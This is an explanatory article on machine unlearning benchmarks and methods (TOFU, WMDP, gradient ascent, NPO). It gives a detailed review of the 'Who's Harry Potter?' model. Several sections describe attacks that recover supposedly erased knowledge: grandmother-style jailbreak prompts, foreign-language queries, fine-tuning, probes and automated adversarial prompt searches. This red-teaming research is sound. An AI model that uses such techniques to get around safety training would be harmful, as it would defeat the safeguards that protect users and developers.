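# Testbeds for Machine Unlearning and What They Show About Safety

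## What is an unlearning testbed, and why use harmless material?

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing chosen knowledge, or the influence of chosen data, from a trained machine-learning model without fully retraining it. Much of the interest in it came from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies delete their personal data, and researchers asked what that right would mean for a model that had already learned from the data. A record in a database is simple to delete, but a language model doesn't store what it learned as separate records. Training spreads the effect of each text over billions of numerical parameters, called weights, and there is no precise way to find the ones that hold a given fact.

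Training a new model without the unwanted data would avoid the problem, but training takes a lot of computation. Llama-2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, took over 184,000 hours of processor time to train. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) reported in *Who's Harry Potter?* that about one more hour was enough to make it stop recalling the Harry Potter books. If the forgetting is real, that saving explains most of the field's appeal.

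Hopes for unlearning have since spread from privacy to copyright and safety. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) quotes the interim international report on AI safety prepared for the 2024 Seoul summit, which said unlearning could help remove capabilities useful for making explosives and biological and chemical weapons, and for carrying out cyberattacks. Yet researchers often try their methods on novels, invented authors or painting styles. Each trial needs a testbed, which is a fixed erasure task, with its data, model and scores, for comparing methods. A testbed is harmless if a leak of the material to be erased would cause no physical harm.

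### Three aims under one name

People who speak of unlearning may want any of three things:

- to remove the influence of particular data, such as one person's records or one book;
- to remove knowledge of a subject, wherever the model picked it up;
- to prevent certain outputs, whatever the model knows.

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for comparing methods, makes a similar distinction between fine-grained unlearning, which targets specific training texts, and open-ended unlearning, which targets a concept and has no defined list of texts behind it. Experiments show that success at one aim does not guarantee success at the others.

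In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected the 50-token passages (tokens are words or pieces of words) that each model could finish word for word when given the first half. They deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages exactly, mostly because near-copies had slipped past the filter. When the team deleted every stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the models could still complete about 1%. These were increasingly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% result therefore reflects the difficulty of deciding what counts as "the data" as much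 as it reflects the models' abilities. The remaining 1% is clearer evidence that a model can produce a text it never saw.

A more familiar example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include people's holiday photographs from Disney World. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse on request.

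Deleting obviously dangerous documents can also fail to remove the capability. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model could work out formulas for toxic molecules from the contents of a high-school chemistry course. Even a model that lacks the knowledge may give the dangerous answer if someone supplies the missing facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data from which they had filtered texts about dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The models did poorly on questions about the filtered material, but could use such information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would if the model had a search tool.

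The opposite failure is to block the output and leave everything else in place. An output filter does this openly by checking what the model writes and withholding the forbidden parts. To recognise Spiderman, the filter must contain information about Spiderman. Changes to the weights can have the same effect less visibly. They can suppress knowledge, which keeps it out of ordinary answers, without removing it from the weights. Bogen and colleagues argue that most methods presented as unlearning for generative models are suppression, and are more like the training that makes chatbots polite.

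Suppression is sometimes enough. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union required Google to remove certain results from the search listings shown to Europeans, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. But for a person who never agreed to the use of their records in training, suppressing a model's output about them is no remedy. A company that publishes its model's weights also cannot rely on filters, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

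### The parts of a testbed

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of how the field measures progress, break an unlearning benchmark into four parts.

An unlearning testbed starts with a model that knows the material to be forgotten. Some testbeds teach the model that material. TOFU trains a model on question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, then tries to make it forget some of them. Others, such as WMDP, which covers hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, target what an existing model has already learned from the internet.

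A testbed may also supply texts for use during unlearning. A method usually receives texts to forget, and often texts to retain, which are meant to preserve the model's other abilities. When a testbed doesn't supply these texts, only the test questions define the unlearning target, and Thaker and colleagues warn that this encourages people to fit their method to the questions.

The test questions include some that the model should now fail and others that it should still pass. In a good testbed, the second group ranges from material close to the target to material far from it. For example, after unlearning some invented authors, a model should still know the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. Questions can also test different abilities. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) describes MUSE as testing whether a model can reproduce the wording of books and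 news articles separately from whether it knows what they report.

The unlearning literature confusingly uses "forget set" for both the texts to unlearn and the questions that check the result, and it uses "retain set" in the same two ways. A method may lower the score on the forget questions while removing little of what the model learned from the forget texts.

The last part of a testbed is the scoring, which measures the model's answers by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, overlap with the original wording, or the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

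This design is the most common in the field. Thaker and colleagues looked at 72 papers from 2024 on unlearning in language models, taken from a public reading list, and found that 82% tested their methods with forget questions and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

### The retrained reference

The natural standard for unlearning is the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way on the same data, minus the texts to forget. A model that never read a novel will still guess some answers about it correctly from names, genre and common sense, so a successfully unlearned model should not score zero on the forget questions. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the task in these terms. Given a model trained on a dataset D, and a part F of D to forget, unlearning should make the model behave like one trained only on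 D without F.

This standard is mostly out of reach for large language models. Outsiders seldom have the training data, and retraining costs too much even for those who do. Testbeds that teach the model their own material avoid this problem. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) only had to repeat a short final stage of training without the chosen authors, because no earlier stage had included them.

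Hazardous knowledge has no such shortcut, which makes the models that O'Brien and colleagues built so useful. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one with all the data and others with dual-use biology filtered out. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training. The models are small by commercial standards, and the team trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The filter was also designed to remove more than it needed to. Still, the set comes close to showing what a model looks like when it has never learned the subject.

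The retraining standard also has a conceptual problem that more money would not solve: someone has to decide what to leave out. A model retrained without Spiderman may still learn the character from photographs of children in Spiderman costumes, but removing everything red, blue or spider-related would make the model lose far more than anyone intended. Two training runs on identical data can also produce models that answer differently, so a testbed can only measure whether an unlearned model's behaviour falls within the range that retraining would produce.

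### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Nearly every comparison includes the same two baseline methods. Both start from ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the training text. Here p is the probability the model now assigns to a passage or answer in the forget set, and p₀ is the probability it assigned before unlearning began.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. It adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible:

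L_GA = average of log p over the forget set

Lowering log p lowers p, so the model becomes less likely to produce the target. But log p falls without limit as p approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum. Zhang and colleagues show for a simple classifier that an example the model has already forgotten still pushes the weights by a step of roughly constant size. The model drifts from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and this damages its other abilities, which depend on the same weights.

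Eldan and Russinovich give a simpler reason. Suppose the text to forget has Harry introduce himself with "My name is", followed by his name. Penalising the model for predicting "Harry" there does little to remove its knowledge of the novels, but damages its knowledge of how people introduce themselves. Most words in any book are similarly predictable from general knowledge of the language, and plain gradient ascent penalises the model for predicting all of them.

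Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to make models forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors. The results came closest to the retrained reference at the sixth step, then got sharply worse. With further training, the models produced gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but the best stopping point varied from case to case with no visible pattern.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is their repair. It adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and keeps only the rejected ones:

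L_NPO = average of (2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

Here β is a positive constant that the user picks. This loss cannot go below zero, however small p becomes. Its effect is easiest to see in the gradient, the direction and size of each adjustment. NPO pushes each example in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start p equals p₀ and w is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With β set to 1, w drops to about 0.18 once an example's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, so NPO pushes less on examples it has already suppressed. As β approaches zero, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. In a simplified setting (logistic regression), Zhang and colleagues prove that the model's weights drift logarithmically with the number of steps under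 NPO and linearly under gradient ascent.

Researchers commonly combine either method with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the texts to keep. With that addition, NPO was the only method in the comparison that could forget 10% of TOFU's authors, pass the testbed's check against the retrained reference, and keep most of the model's other abilities. This makes NPO more stable, but its formula acts on the probability of particular answers, and suppression would also lower that probability.

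### Why use harmless targets?

Testbeds use harmless material partly for practical reasons. Eldan and Russinovich could post their altered model online and let strangers attack it. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology texts supplied with WMDP as material to forget are available only to researchers who apply for them. Harmless answers are also easier to check. When the altered Llama model named Harry Potter's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon", any reader could see that it was wrong, whereas grading an answer on viral genetics takes a specialist. And if the erasure fails, or someone publishes a way to undo it, the model reveals only the plot of a children's book.

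Invented material also gives researchers more control. Maini and colleagues know exactly where their model learned about its 200 invented authors, while nobody can know this for a subject that appears all over the web.

These targets are not always stand-ins for something more dangerous. Copyright was the main motive for the Harry Potter experiment, and privacy was the main motive for TOFU, in which an invented author represents a private citizen mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. Testing whether a model can forget such a person doesn't require material about bioweapons. Problems arise when people apply the results to knowledge about weapons.

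### Three questions of validity

A model may decline to answer, or answer wrongly, and still hold the knowledge, so a score based on its answers may not measure removal. Dorna and colleagues tested such scores on 30 models that had learned some of TOFU's material and 30 that had not, measuring how well each score separated the two groups. A common measure of word overlap reached 0.79, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. So it was wrong fairly often, even though nobody had tried to hide what the models knew.

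An unlearning score may not hold when the test questions change. Thaker and colleagues found that mildly rewording and recombining the questions, in ways not designed to trick the model, could bring back supposedly forgotten answers or expose damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) argues that tests for models that handle both images and text may overstate forgetting because the scores may not carry over to unseen examples. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) finds that existing benchmarks don't actively try to extract the forgotten information and leave out harmless questions close to the forbidden subject.

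Scores on harmless material may not predict results on hazardous material, and experiments are needed to find out how far results carry over. Eldan and Russinovich expected their technique to have trouble with non-fiction and textbooks, and a novel full of made-up names is very easy to distinguish from other text. Maini and colleagues were optimistic about forgetting people who appear in only a few documents, but knowledge useful for weapons is spread through textbooks and journals, and much of it is inseparable from ordinary biology and chemistry. People who would try to recover that knowledge also have stronger motives than someone trying to recover details of a novel. On the other hand, the same few methods are tested on both kinds of material, and a flaw such as the runaway loss of gradient ascent doesn't depend on the subject of the text.

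## Was Harry Potter really removed from a language model?

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich, two researchers at Microsoft, wrote that they had effectively erased a language model's ability to produce or recall anything about Harry Potter. They altered Llama-2-7B-chat, the conversational version of Llama-2-7B, and researchers call the result the WHP model, after the paper's title, *Who's Harry Potter?*. Several groups have since tried to recover Harry Potter knowledge from the model, and their results depend heavily on how they ask their questions.

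### How the method works

The method estimates what a model never trained on the books would have predicted at each word in them. If these estimates are good, ordinary fine-tuning (a short round of further training) could teach the real model to imitate such a model. Eldan and Russinovich call the estimates generic predictions and combine two ways of finding them.

One way to find the words tied to Harry Potter is to train the model further on the material it should forget. "Who's Harry Potter?" trained Llama-2 for three more passes over 2.1 million tokens of the novels and about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting "reinforced" model brings up Harry Potter even when the prompt doesn't mention the books. For example, it continues "His best friends were" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger. A word that becomes more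 likely after this extra training is probably tied to Harry Potter.

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The generic prediction comes from comparing the logits of the two models:

v_generic = v_baseline − α·ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here v_baseline and v_reinforced are the logits of the original and reinforced models. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The constant α sets the strength of the adjustment, and Eldan and Russinovich set it to 5.

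Suppose Hermione is clutching at somebody, and the next word in the book is "Ron". To use invented numbers, "Ron" has a logit of 8 in the original model and 9 in the reinforced one, so its generic logit is 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. The logit for "her" falls from 5 to 4.5. ReLU turns the fall into zero, so the generic logit for "her" stays at 5. This is now higher than the logit for "Ron", so "her" becomes the label, the word that the model will learn to predict at this point. In a passage of the real training data, the label for "Ron" was also "her". Without ReLU, the logit for "her" would have risen to 7.5 just because the reinforced model gave it a lower logit. Eldan and Russinovich found that the version with ReLU seemed to work better.

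The comparison fails when the extra training only changes the ranking among Potter names. If the logit for "Ron" falls from 8 to 7.8 while the logit for "Hermione" rises from 7 to 8.5, the formula lowers "Hermione" to −0.5 and leaves "Ron" with the highest logit. It also fails when a passage already names the main characters. The original model then gives the Potter continuation almost all the probability, so further training barely changes the logits and there is little to subtract.

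For such cases Eldan and Russinovich built a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. They used GPT-4 to pick out distinctive names and expressions in passages from the books and suggest an ordinary equivalent for each. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Harry became "Jon". They then ran the original model on the translated text and used its predictions for Jon as the generic predictions for Harry. The model would continue "Harry Potter studies" with magic, but with an ordinary name in its place, it might continue with art or the sciences.

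Eldan and Russinovich wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, so they trained their model to continue text containing the original names as if those names were ordinary ones. Renaming Harry to Jon inside the model would have been simpler, but it would have removed nothing, because anyone could have asked about Jon and translated the answer back.

The full procedure cuts the text into blocks of 512 tokens. For each block, the original model is run on the translated version and the reinforced model on the real one. The formula combines their logits, with the original model's logits on the translated text as v_baseline. The token with the highest result becomes the label. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model on the real text with these labels, using roughly 150 small weight updates. Since the context still contained "Hermione" and "Ron", the model learned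 to produce other continuations where it would normally have produced Potter ones.

The dictionary also caused inconsistencies. When Harry introduces himself in the text, the label for his name is "Jon", so the model learns to have Harry give the wrong name. Eldan and Russinovich saw such errors in the model's output and reduced them by leaving repeated names out of the training loss and lowering the scores of replacement names that had already come up.

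They also tried each half of the method alone. Using only the reinforced model didn't stop the language model from naming Harry's best friends. Using only the dictionary could suppress Potter content as well as the full method did, but it damaged other abilities more. It scored 0.61 on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, compared with about 0.66 for the full method.

### Why the model invents answers

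The WHP model rarely responds that it doesn't know an answer. When asked who Harry Potter is, it describes "a British actor, writer, and director". In their blog post about the work, Eldan and Russinovich attributed these invented answers to Llama-2's tendency to make things up when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name.

The labels probably contribute too. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, treated the swap of names as a thought experiment about a person whose life might have gone differently. A model that knows nothing about the person should spread its bets over all the lives that person could have had. That suggests averaging over many replacement names:

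p_target = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the original model's prediction after swapping in one replacement name, p₂ its prediction after swapping in another, and so on. Eldan and Russinovich's method uses a single replacement (N = 1), so the model learns to confidently give the details of one other person's life. When many replacements are used, no particular birthplace or profession stands out, and answers such as "I don't know" become more likely.

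Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat with 100 lesser-known real people who have Wikipedia pages. With 20 replacement names, over 90% of the model's answers to questions about these people indicated that the information was unavailable. With fewer names, the model made up more answers. They also changed each replacement name back to the original in the predictions, so that Harry would still introduce himself as Harry.

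Their version of the original method did clearly worse than the improved one on these people, and on TOFU's invented authors it failed the check against the retrained reference model. They couldn't get the code and had to rebuild the method from the paper, so some of the weakness may come from their reconstruction. But their repaired version also beat it when using only a single name, which points to flaws in the original design.

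### The familiarity score

To measure how much knowledge of Harry Potter remained in the WHP model, Eldan and Russinovich collected 300 prompts. GPT-4 wrote each one from a random passage of about 300 words in the books, as an unfinished sentence that a reader of the series could complete. GPT-4 then graded the model's completions, and the total is the familiarity score. A name or detail found only in Harry Potter earned full marks. A detail merely typical of the books' themes, such as a wizard when nothing in the prompt suggested one, earned a fifth as much, and a lucky guess earned nothing.

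They also picked 30 prompts for which they could inspect the next token directly. They sorted the likely tokens by hand into Potter-specific and generic ones, and added up the model's probabilities for the Potter-specific ones. For "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 22% to zero during fine-tuning, while that of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
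|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (300 completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (30 token probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge (school science) | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

Familiarity fell by about 98% over 120 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. Scores on seven general benchmarks fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points over the same 120 steps. Eldan and Russinovich also added the books to the training data of Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model, repeated the experiment, and reported very similar results.

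Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The WHP model included "Hogwarts School for Magic" in a list of famous fictional schools and attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by another writer. It also still gave "Mudblood" as the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. They argued that none of these leaks required training on the books, since all were at the level of a Wikipedia article. They suspected that the model had learned them from texts about merchandise or the theme park, which they hadn't tried to unlearn.

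This defence works if the goal was to remove the influence of the novels. It doesn't support their broader claim to have erased Potter-related content in general, and they deliberately included encyclopedia-style entries in the texts to unlearn.

### Leaks in answer to simple questions

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) audited the WHP model soon after its release. The researchers had developed a score for judging whether a text was in a model's training data, and they applied it to about 1,000 passages from the first four books. For 188 passages, the score was nearly the same under the WHP model as under the original Llama-2. They then gave the WHP model the first 200 words of each of these passages. For 10 of them, GPT-4 judged that the model produced a continuation very similar to the real story.

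Ten passages out of 1,000 is not many, and two hundred words of a novel make what comes next much easier to predict. The same team's trivia questions give stronger evidence that the WHP model retained knowledge of the books. It correctly named Hagrid's giant spider as Aragog and the curse for causing unbearable pain as "Crucio". It also answered that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts bank, but placed the bank in "the Harry Roper series by T.L. Knighton", and that "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but attributed the spell to a series called "Magic for Good". In these last two answers, only the series was wrong. Replacing distinctive names could easily have this effect.

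Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, found leaks with even less effort. He ran a converted copy of the WHP model on his home computer with default settings and tried ten prompts. Two answers named Harry Potter. Another two came close, one with a "Harry Harris" series and one with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". When he asked what a muggle is, the first answer mentioned Harry Harris. The second traced the word to "the Harry Potter book series by Terry Pratchett" and defined it as a person without magic. The model picks its words partly at random, so a test that takes only one answer per prompt can miss a leak that would appear in the next answer.

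A later prompt, outside the original ten, described a man in Britain whose name, Harry Potter, made his life ridiculous. The model replied that he shared his name with the hero of J.K. Rowling's series, "The Boy Who Lived".

Shostack hadn't read the whole paper before he began. He thought this helped, because otherwise he would have assumed that a word as obvious as "muggle" was already in the dictionary and not tried it. His experiment refutes the claim that the model can no longer produce Potter content. It doesn't show how much of the novels remains, because it is tiny and has no comparison model, and people who have never read the books know what a muggle is.

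### Eight tests of the same model

In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the same tests on the WHP model and the original Llama-2 to see how much of the gap between them remained. With plain prompts, the WHP model's familiarity was 0.09, 77% below the original's.

They first tried to raise that score. They translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. Both models did worse, and the WHP model still scored lower than the other, so the unlearning seemed to carry over to other languages. Then they tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. In one, the user asks for help remembering the books their grandmother used to read aloud. The jailbreaks raised the WHP model's familiarity modestly, as did adding the opening lines of the first book, or a general summary of the series, to the prompt.

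Further training had a larger effect. Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned both models on sentences from the first three books and tested them on the whole series. After 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, the WHP model's familiarity came close to that of the original Llama-2 before any extra training. The original also improved with the extra training and stayed ahead.

They then replaced the familiarity score with 1,239 trivia questions written by GPT-4. On questions with two possible answers, the gap between the models was much smaller. On questions that needed a short written answer, the WHP model did slightly better than the original. There was no Llama-2 trained without Harry Potter to compare with, so it's hard to say what score real removal would have produced. But it would be very odd for a model that had lost its knowledge of the books to answer questions about them as well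 as before.

They also looked for the answers inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier used to read information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. When the wrong answer was easy to spot, probes identified the right answer as accurately from the WHP model's activations as from Llama-2's, and more accurately than Llama-2 did when asked. When the wrong answers were more plausible, probes trained on labelled examples did a little worse on the WHP model than on Llama-2. Probes trained without labels gave erratic results on these questions for both models. The harder questions are the better test, because a probe might get some easy ones right from general clues, and even on the harder ones unlearning made only a small difference.

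In the last of the eight tests, Lynch and colleagues checked for damage to neighbouring knowledge. They used about 50 prompts on each of five related subjects and found that the WHP model had become less familiar with four of them. English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films were among the clearest losses. The films are arguably part of the unlearning target, but English mythology isn't. The general benchmarks in the original paper couldn't have shown this damage, because none of them covers a subject so close to the books.

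Eldan and Russinovich had expected some losses of this kind and proposed to repair them by fine-tuning the model on whatever it should have kept. That may work for English mythology, but it's risky for general articles about Harry Potter, because fine-tuning on a small part of the novels restored much of the model's familiarity with the rest.

### Why one study found a 98% drop and the other 77%

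The two papers report different results for what should be the same measurement. In the original paper, the familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, a drop of 97.6%. In Lynch and colleagues' figures, the WHP model scores 0.09, and the score for the original Llama-2 works out to about 0.39. Both scores are higher than in the original paper, but the WHP model's is more than ten times higher.

The grading weights don't explain this, because Lynch and colleagues gave 1 point for an explicit reference and 0.2 for a thematic one, the same five-to-one ratio that Eldan and Russinovich used. But they used a different grader, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released after the original paper appeared, and they limited completions to 20 tokens. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, also noticed that Lynch's numbers differed slightly from theirs. Citing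 a conversation with Guo, they suggested that the grading model might be the cause.

A grader that gives too much credit would have this effect. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) tried the original grading instructions with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 50 questions. Even when they counted only the top grade, just 28% of the answers it flagged as showing Potter knowledge really did. Such false positives would add a similar amount to both models' scores. If we add 0.09 to the original figures, we get 0.38 for Llama-2 and about 0.10 for the WHP model, a drop of roughly 75%, close to what Lynch and colleagues found.

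False alarms barely change the score of a model that often mentions Hogwarts, but they can make up nearly the whole score of one that almost never does. Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate at grading and read the final model's completions by hand, which would have removed many false alarms. Given the arithmetic, the grader is the most likely cause, but confirming this would require running both graders on the same completions. If this is right, the 77% is weak evidence that the WHP model knew more than its makers thought. The trivia results are much better evidence.

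### Why familiarity flatters this method

To score well on familiarity, a model has to write something that belongs to Harry Potter and wasn't in the prompt, usually a distinctive name or term. The WHP method trains the model to replace those words, so a model that could recount every chapter but with the wrong names would score very low. Lynch and colleagues' two-choice questions only required an answer of "A" or "B", so avoiding Potter's vocabulary didn't hide any remaining knowledge.

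This can't be the whole explanation, because the WHP model also did well on questions that needed a written answer, and many of those ask for a name. The form of the prompt seems to matter too. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the model on running text and tested it mostly by having it continue unfinished sentences, so the new habit may not carry over to direct questions.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) supports this reading. When its research team asked the WHP model questions in Russian, the model answered correctly, although Lynch and colleagues had found that the unlearning carried over to Russian. The two results are compatible if Lynch's Russian test measured the habit of completing sentences and this one measured the knowledge itself. Unlearning had made the right answers less probable, but they were still more probable than wrong ones.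 The team also searched for prompts that would force an answer without hinting at its content. These drew out 57% of the Potter answers from the original Llama-2 and 50% from the WHP model.

Together, the tests suggest that fine-tuning mainly changed how the model continues text in the style of the books. The small gaps on hard questions and forced answers are evidence that some knowledge may be gone, but most of the knowledge these tests could detect was still there.

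### Telling the model to pretend

Another method, which takes even less compute, is to instruct the model and leave its weights unchanged. Thaker and colleagues put an instruction before each of the 300 prompts, telling the model to answer as though it had never known of Harry Potter and not to mention that it had unlearned anything.

With this instruction, Llama-2-7B's familiarity score fell by half, though the model followed the instruction poorly. In one answer, it claimed not to know and then correctly named the Polyjuice Potion. The larger Llama-2-13B followed the instruction better and scored lower than the 7B model did after 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning. GPT-4, which often said that it had no information, scored lower than all the Llama-2 models, including the fine-tuned ones.

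The abstract of *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter*, another version of this work, describes the results as comparable to fine-tuning. Lynch and colleagues judged prompting less favourably. They also told Llama-2-7B to feign ignorance, in one case by pleading that copyright lawyers must not find out. The model's familiarity with Harry Potter fell but stayed above the WHP model's. The two studies' measurements agree more than their conclusions, since fine-tuning beat prompting on the 7B model in both. Thaker and colleagues based their stronger claim on larger models, and acknowledged that they had no fine-tuned versions of those models to compare.

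The instruction also lowered the 7B model's accuracy on some tests unrelated to Harry Potter, probably because the model was reacting to the unusual wording. On HellaSwag, accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, which is worse than guessing among the test's four options. It fell about ten points on an easier science test, but barely changed on two others. Fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered HellaSwag accuracy by only two points.

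Prompting is still a useful check on the familiarity score. An instruction can't remove anything from the weights, yet it halved the score, so a low score alone can't establish that knowledge of the books has been removed from a model.

### Leakage in larger models and other methods

All these tests used one released model. To and Le applied Eldan and Russinovich's method and three alternatives, gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and task vectors, to four models. A task vector is the change in a model's weights produced by training on some material, and subtracting it is meant to undo what the model learned from that material.

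Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization ruined the models' ability to write ordinary text. For the other two methods, To and Le counted how many of about 250 prompts produced at least one correct Potter reference. They then used a program to search for strings of characters that would produce such a reference when added to the prompt, and counted again. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a correct reference.

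| Model | Original model | WHP method, plain prompts | WHP method, after search | Task vectors, plain prompts | Task vectors, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-2.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 32.7 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 0.04 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 69.7 | 15.5 | 53.4 | 29.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.6 | 22.7 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 84.9 |

Eldan and Russinovich's method held up fairly well on Llama-2-7B, the model they designed it for. No plain prompt produced a leak, and the search found one for only about one prompt in twelve. Task vectors seem to have done even better, but they left the model barely able to write, so it could not leak much about Harry Potter. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from about 12 to 1,867.

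On the two more capable models, the WHP method left leaks even with plain prompts, and the search brought out references for more than half of the prompts. To and Le conclude that the method hides knowledge in larger models more than it removes it. That may be right, but their search probably overstates how much was hidden. It steered the models towards an opening such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is", which already supplies the subject. OPT-2.7B had shown no knowledge of the books before unlearning, yet the search still got references out of it in 5.2% of cases after the WHP method. To and Le also didn't run the search on the original models, so we can't tell how many leaks it would have found without unlearning. The plain prompts avoid these problems, and their results show that the method worked much less well on Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B than on the 7B model it became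 known for.

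## What do invented authors, whole books and real people test?

A copy of Llama-2 trained without Harry Potter would have settled much of the argument over the WHP model, but nobody had one. Two popular testbeds, TOFU and MUSE, avoid this problem by training a model on the material to be forgotten, which makes it possible to train another model without it for comparison. RWKU, a third testbed, targets real people whom models have already learned about, and has no such comparison.

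### TOFU: authors who never existed

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors. In a trial run with a generic prompt, most of the invented authors were born in the 1970s, often in August, and their book titles used words such as "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". A model might guess such details without having learned them. The team therefore specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in the prompt, and took title words from a list of real books.

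They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 on all 4,000 pairs for five passes. They measured what the models had learned with ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the correct answer's words that the model reproduces in the same order. Llama-2 scored 0.36 before it had seen any text about these people and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's answers are wordy, so a model can get some overlap by using similar phrasing without knowing the fact.

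The task is to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, which is 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. Because the authors are invented, retraining the reference model takes only five passes over the remaining answers.

TOFU compares the two models through a score called the truth ratio:

truth ratio = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of a reworded correct answer)

Maini and colleagues raise each answer's probability to the power of one over its length in tokens, so that long answers don't score lower just because they are long. They reword the correct answer because fine-tuning may have made its original wording unusually probable.

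One question asks which genre Carmen Montenegro mainly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong answers is romance. In an example with invented numbers, a model trained on facts about her might give the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and the wrong ones 0.12 on average, for a truth ratio of 0.2. A model that was never trained on those facts might give 0.30 and 0.27, for a ratio of 0.9. If unlearning lowers the correct answer to 0.02 and leaves the wrong ones at 0.20, the ratio is 10, and someone could identify the correct answer by its unusually low probability.

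The forget-quality test compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference over all the forget questions. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks at the share of questions with a truth ratio below a given value and finds the point where the two models differ most. Call that largest gap D. If both models answer the same N questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give works out to

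p = 2 × exp(−N × D²)

with a maximum of 1. A high p-value means that the test can't tell the two models apart, and the usual threshold for a pass is 0.05.

If 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5, compared with 40% of the reference's, and the gap is no wider at any other value, then D is 0.2. The 1% task has two authors to forget and 40 questions, so p is about 0.40 and the model passes easily. On the 10% task, with 20 authors and 400 questions, the same gap gives a p of about 0.0000002, and the model clearly fails. A pass on the 1% task is therefore much weaker evidence than a pass on the 10% task.

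The test gives sensible results on models with a known training history. Maini and colleagues compared pairs of reference models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data, using authors that neither model in a pair had been trained on, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. When they compared a model trained on all the authors with the 90% reference, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹.

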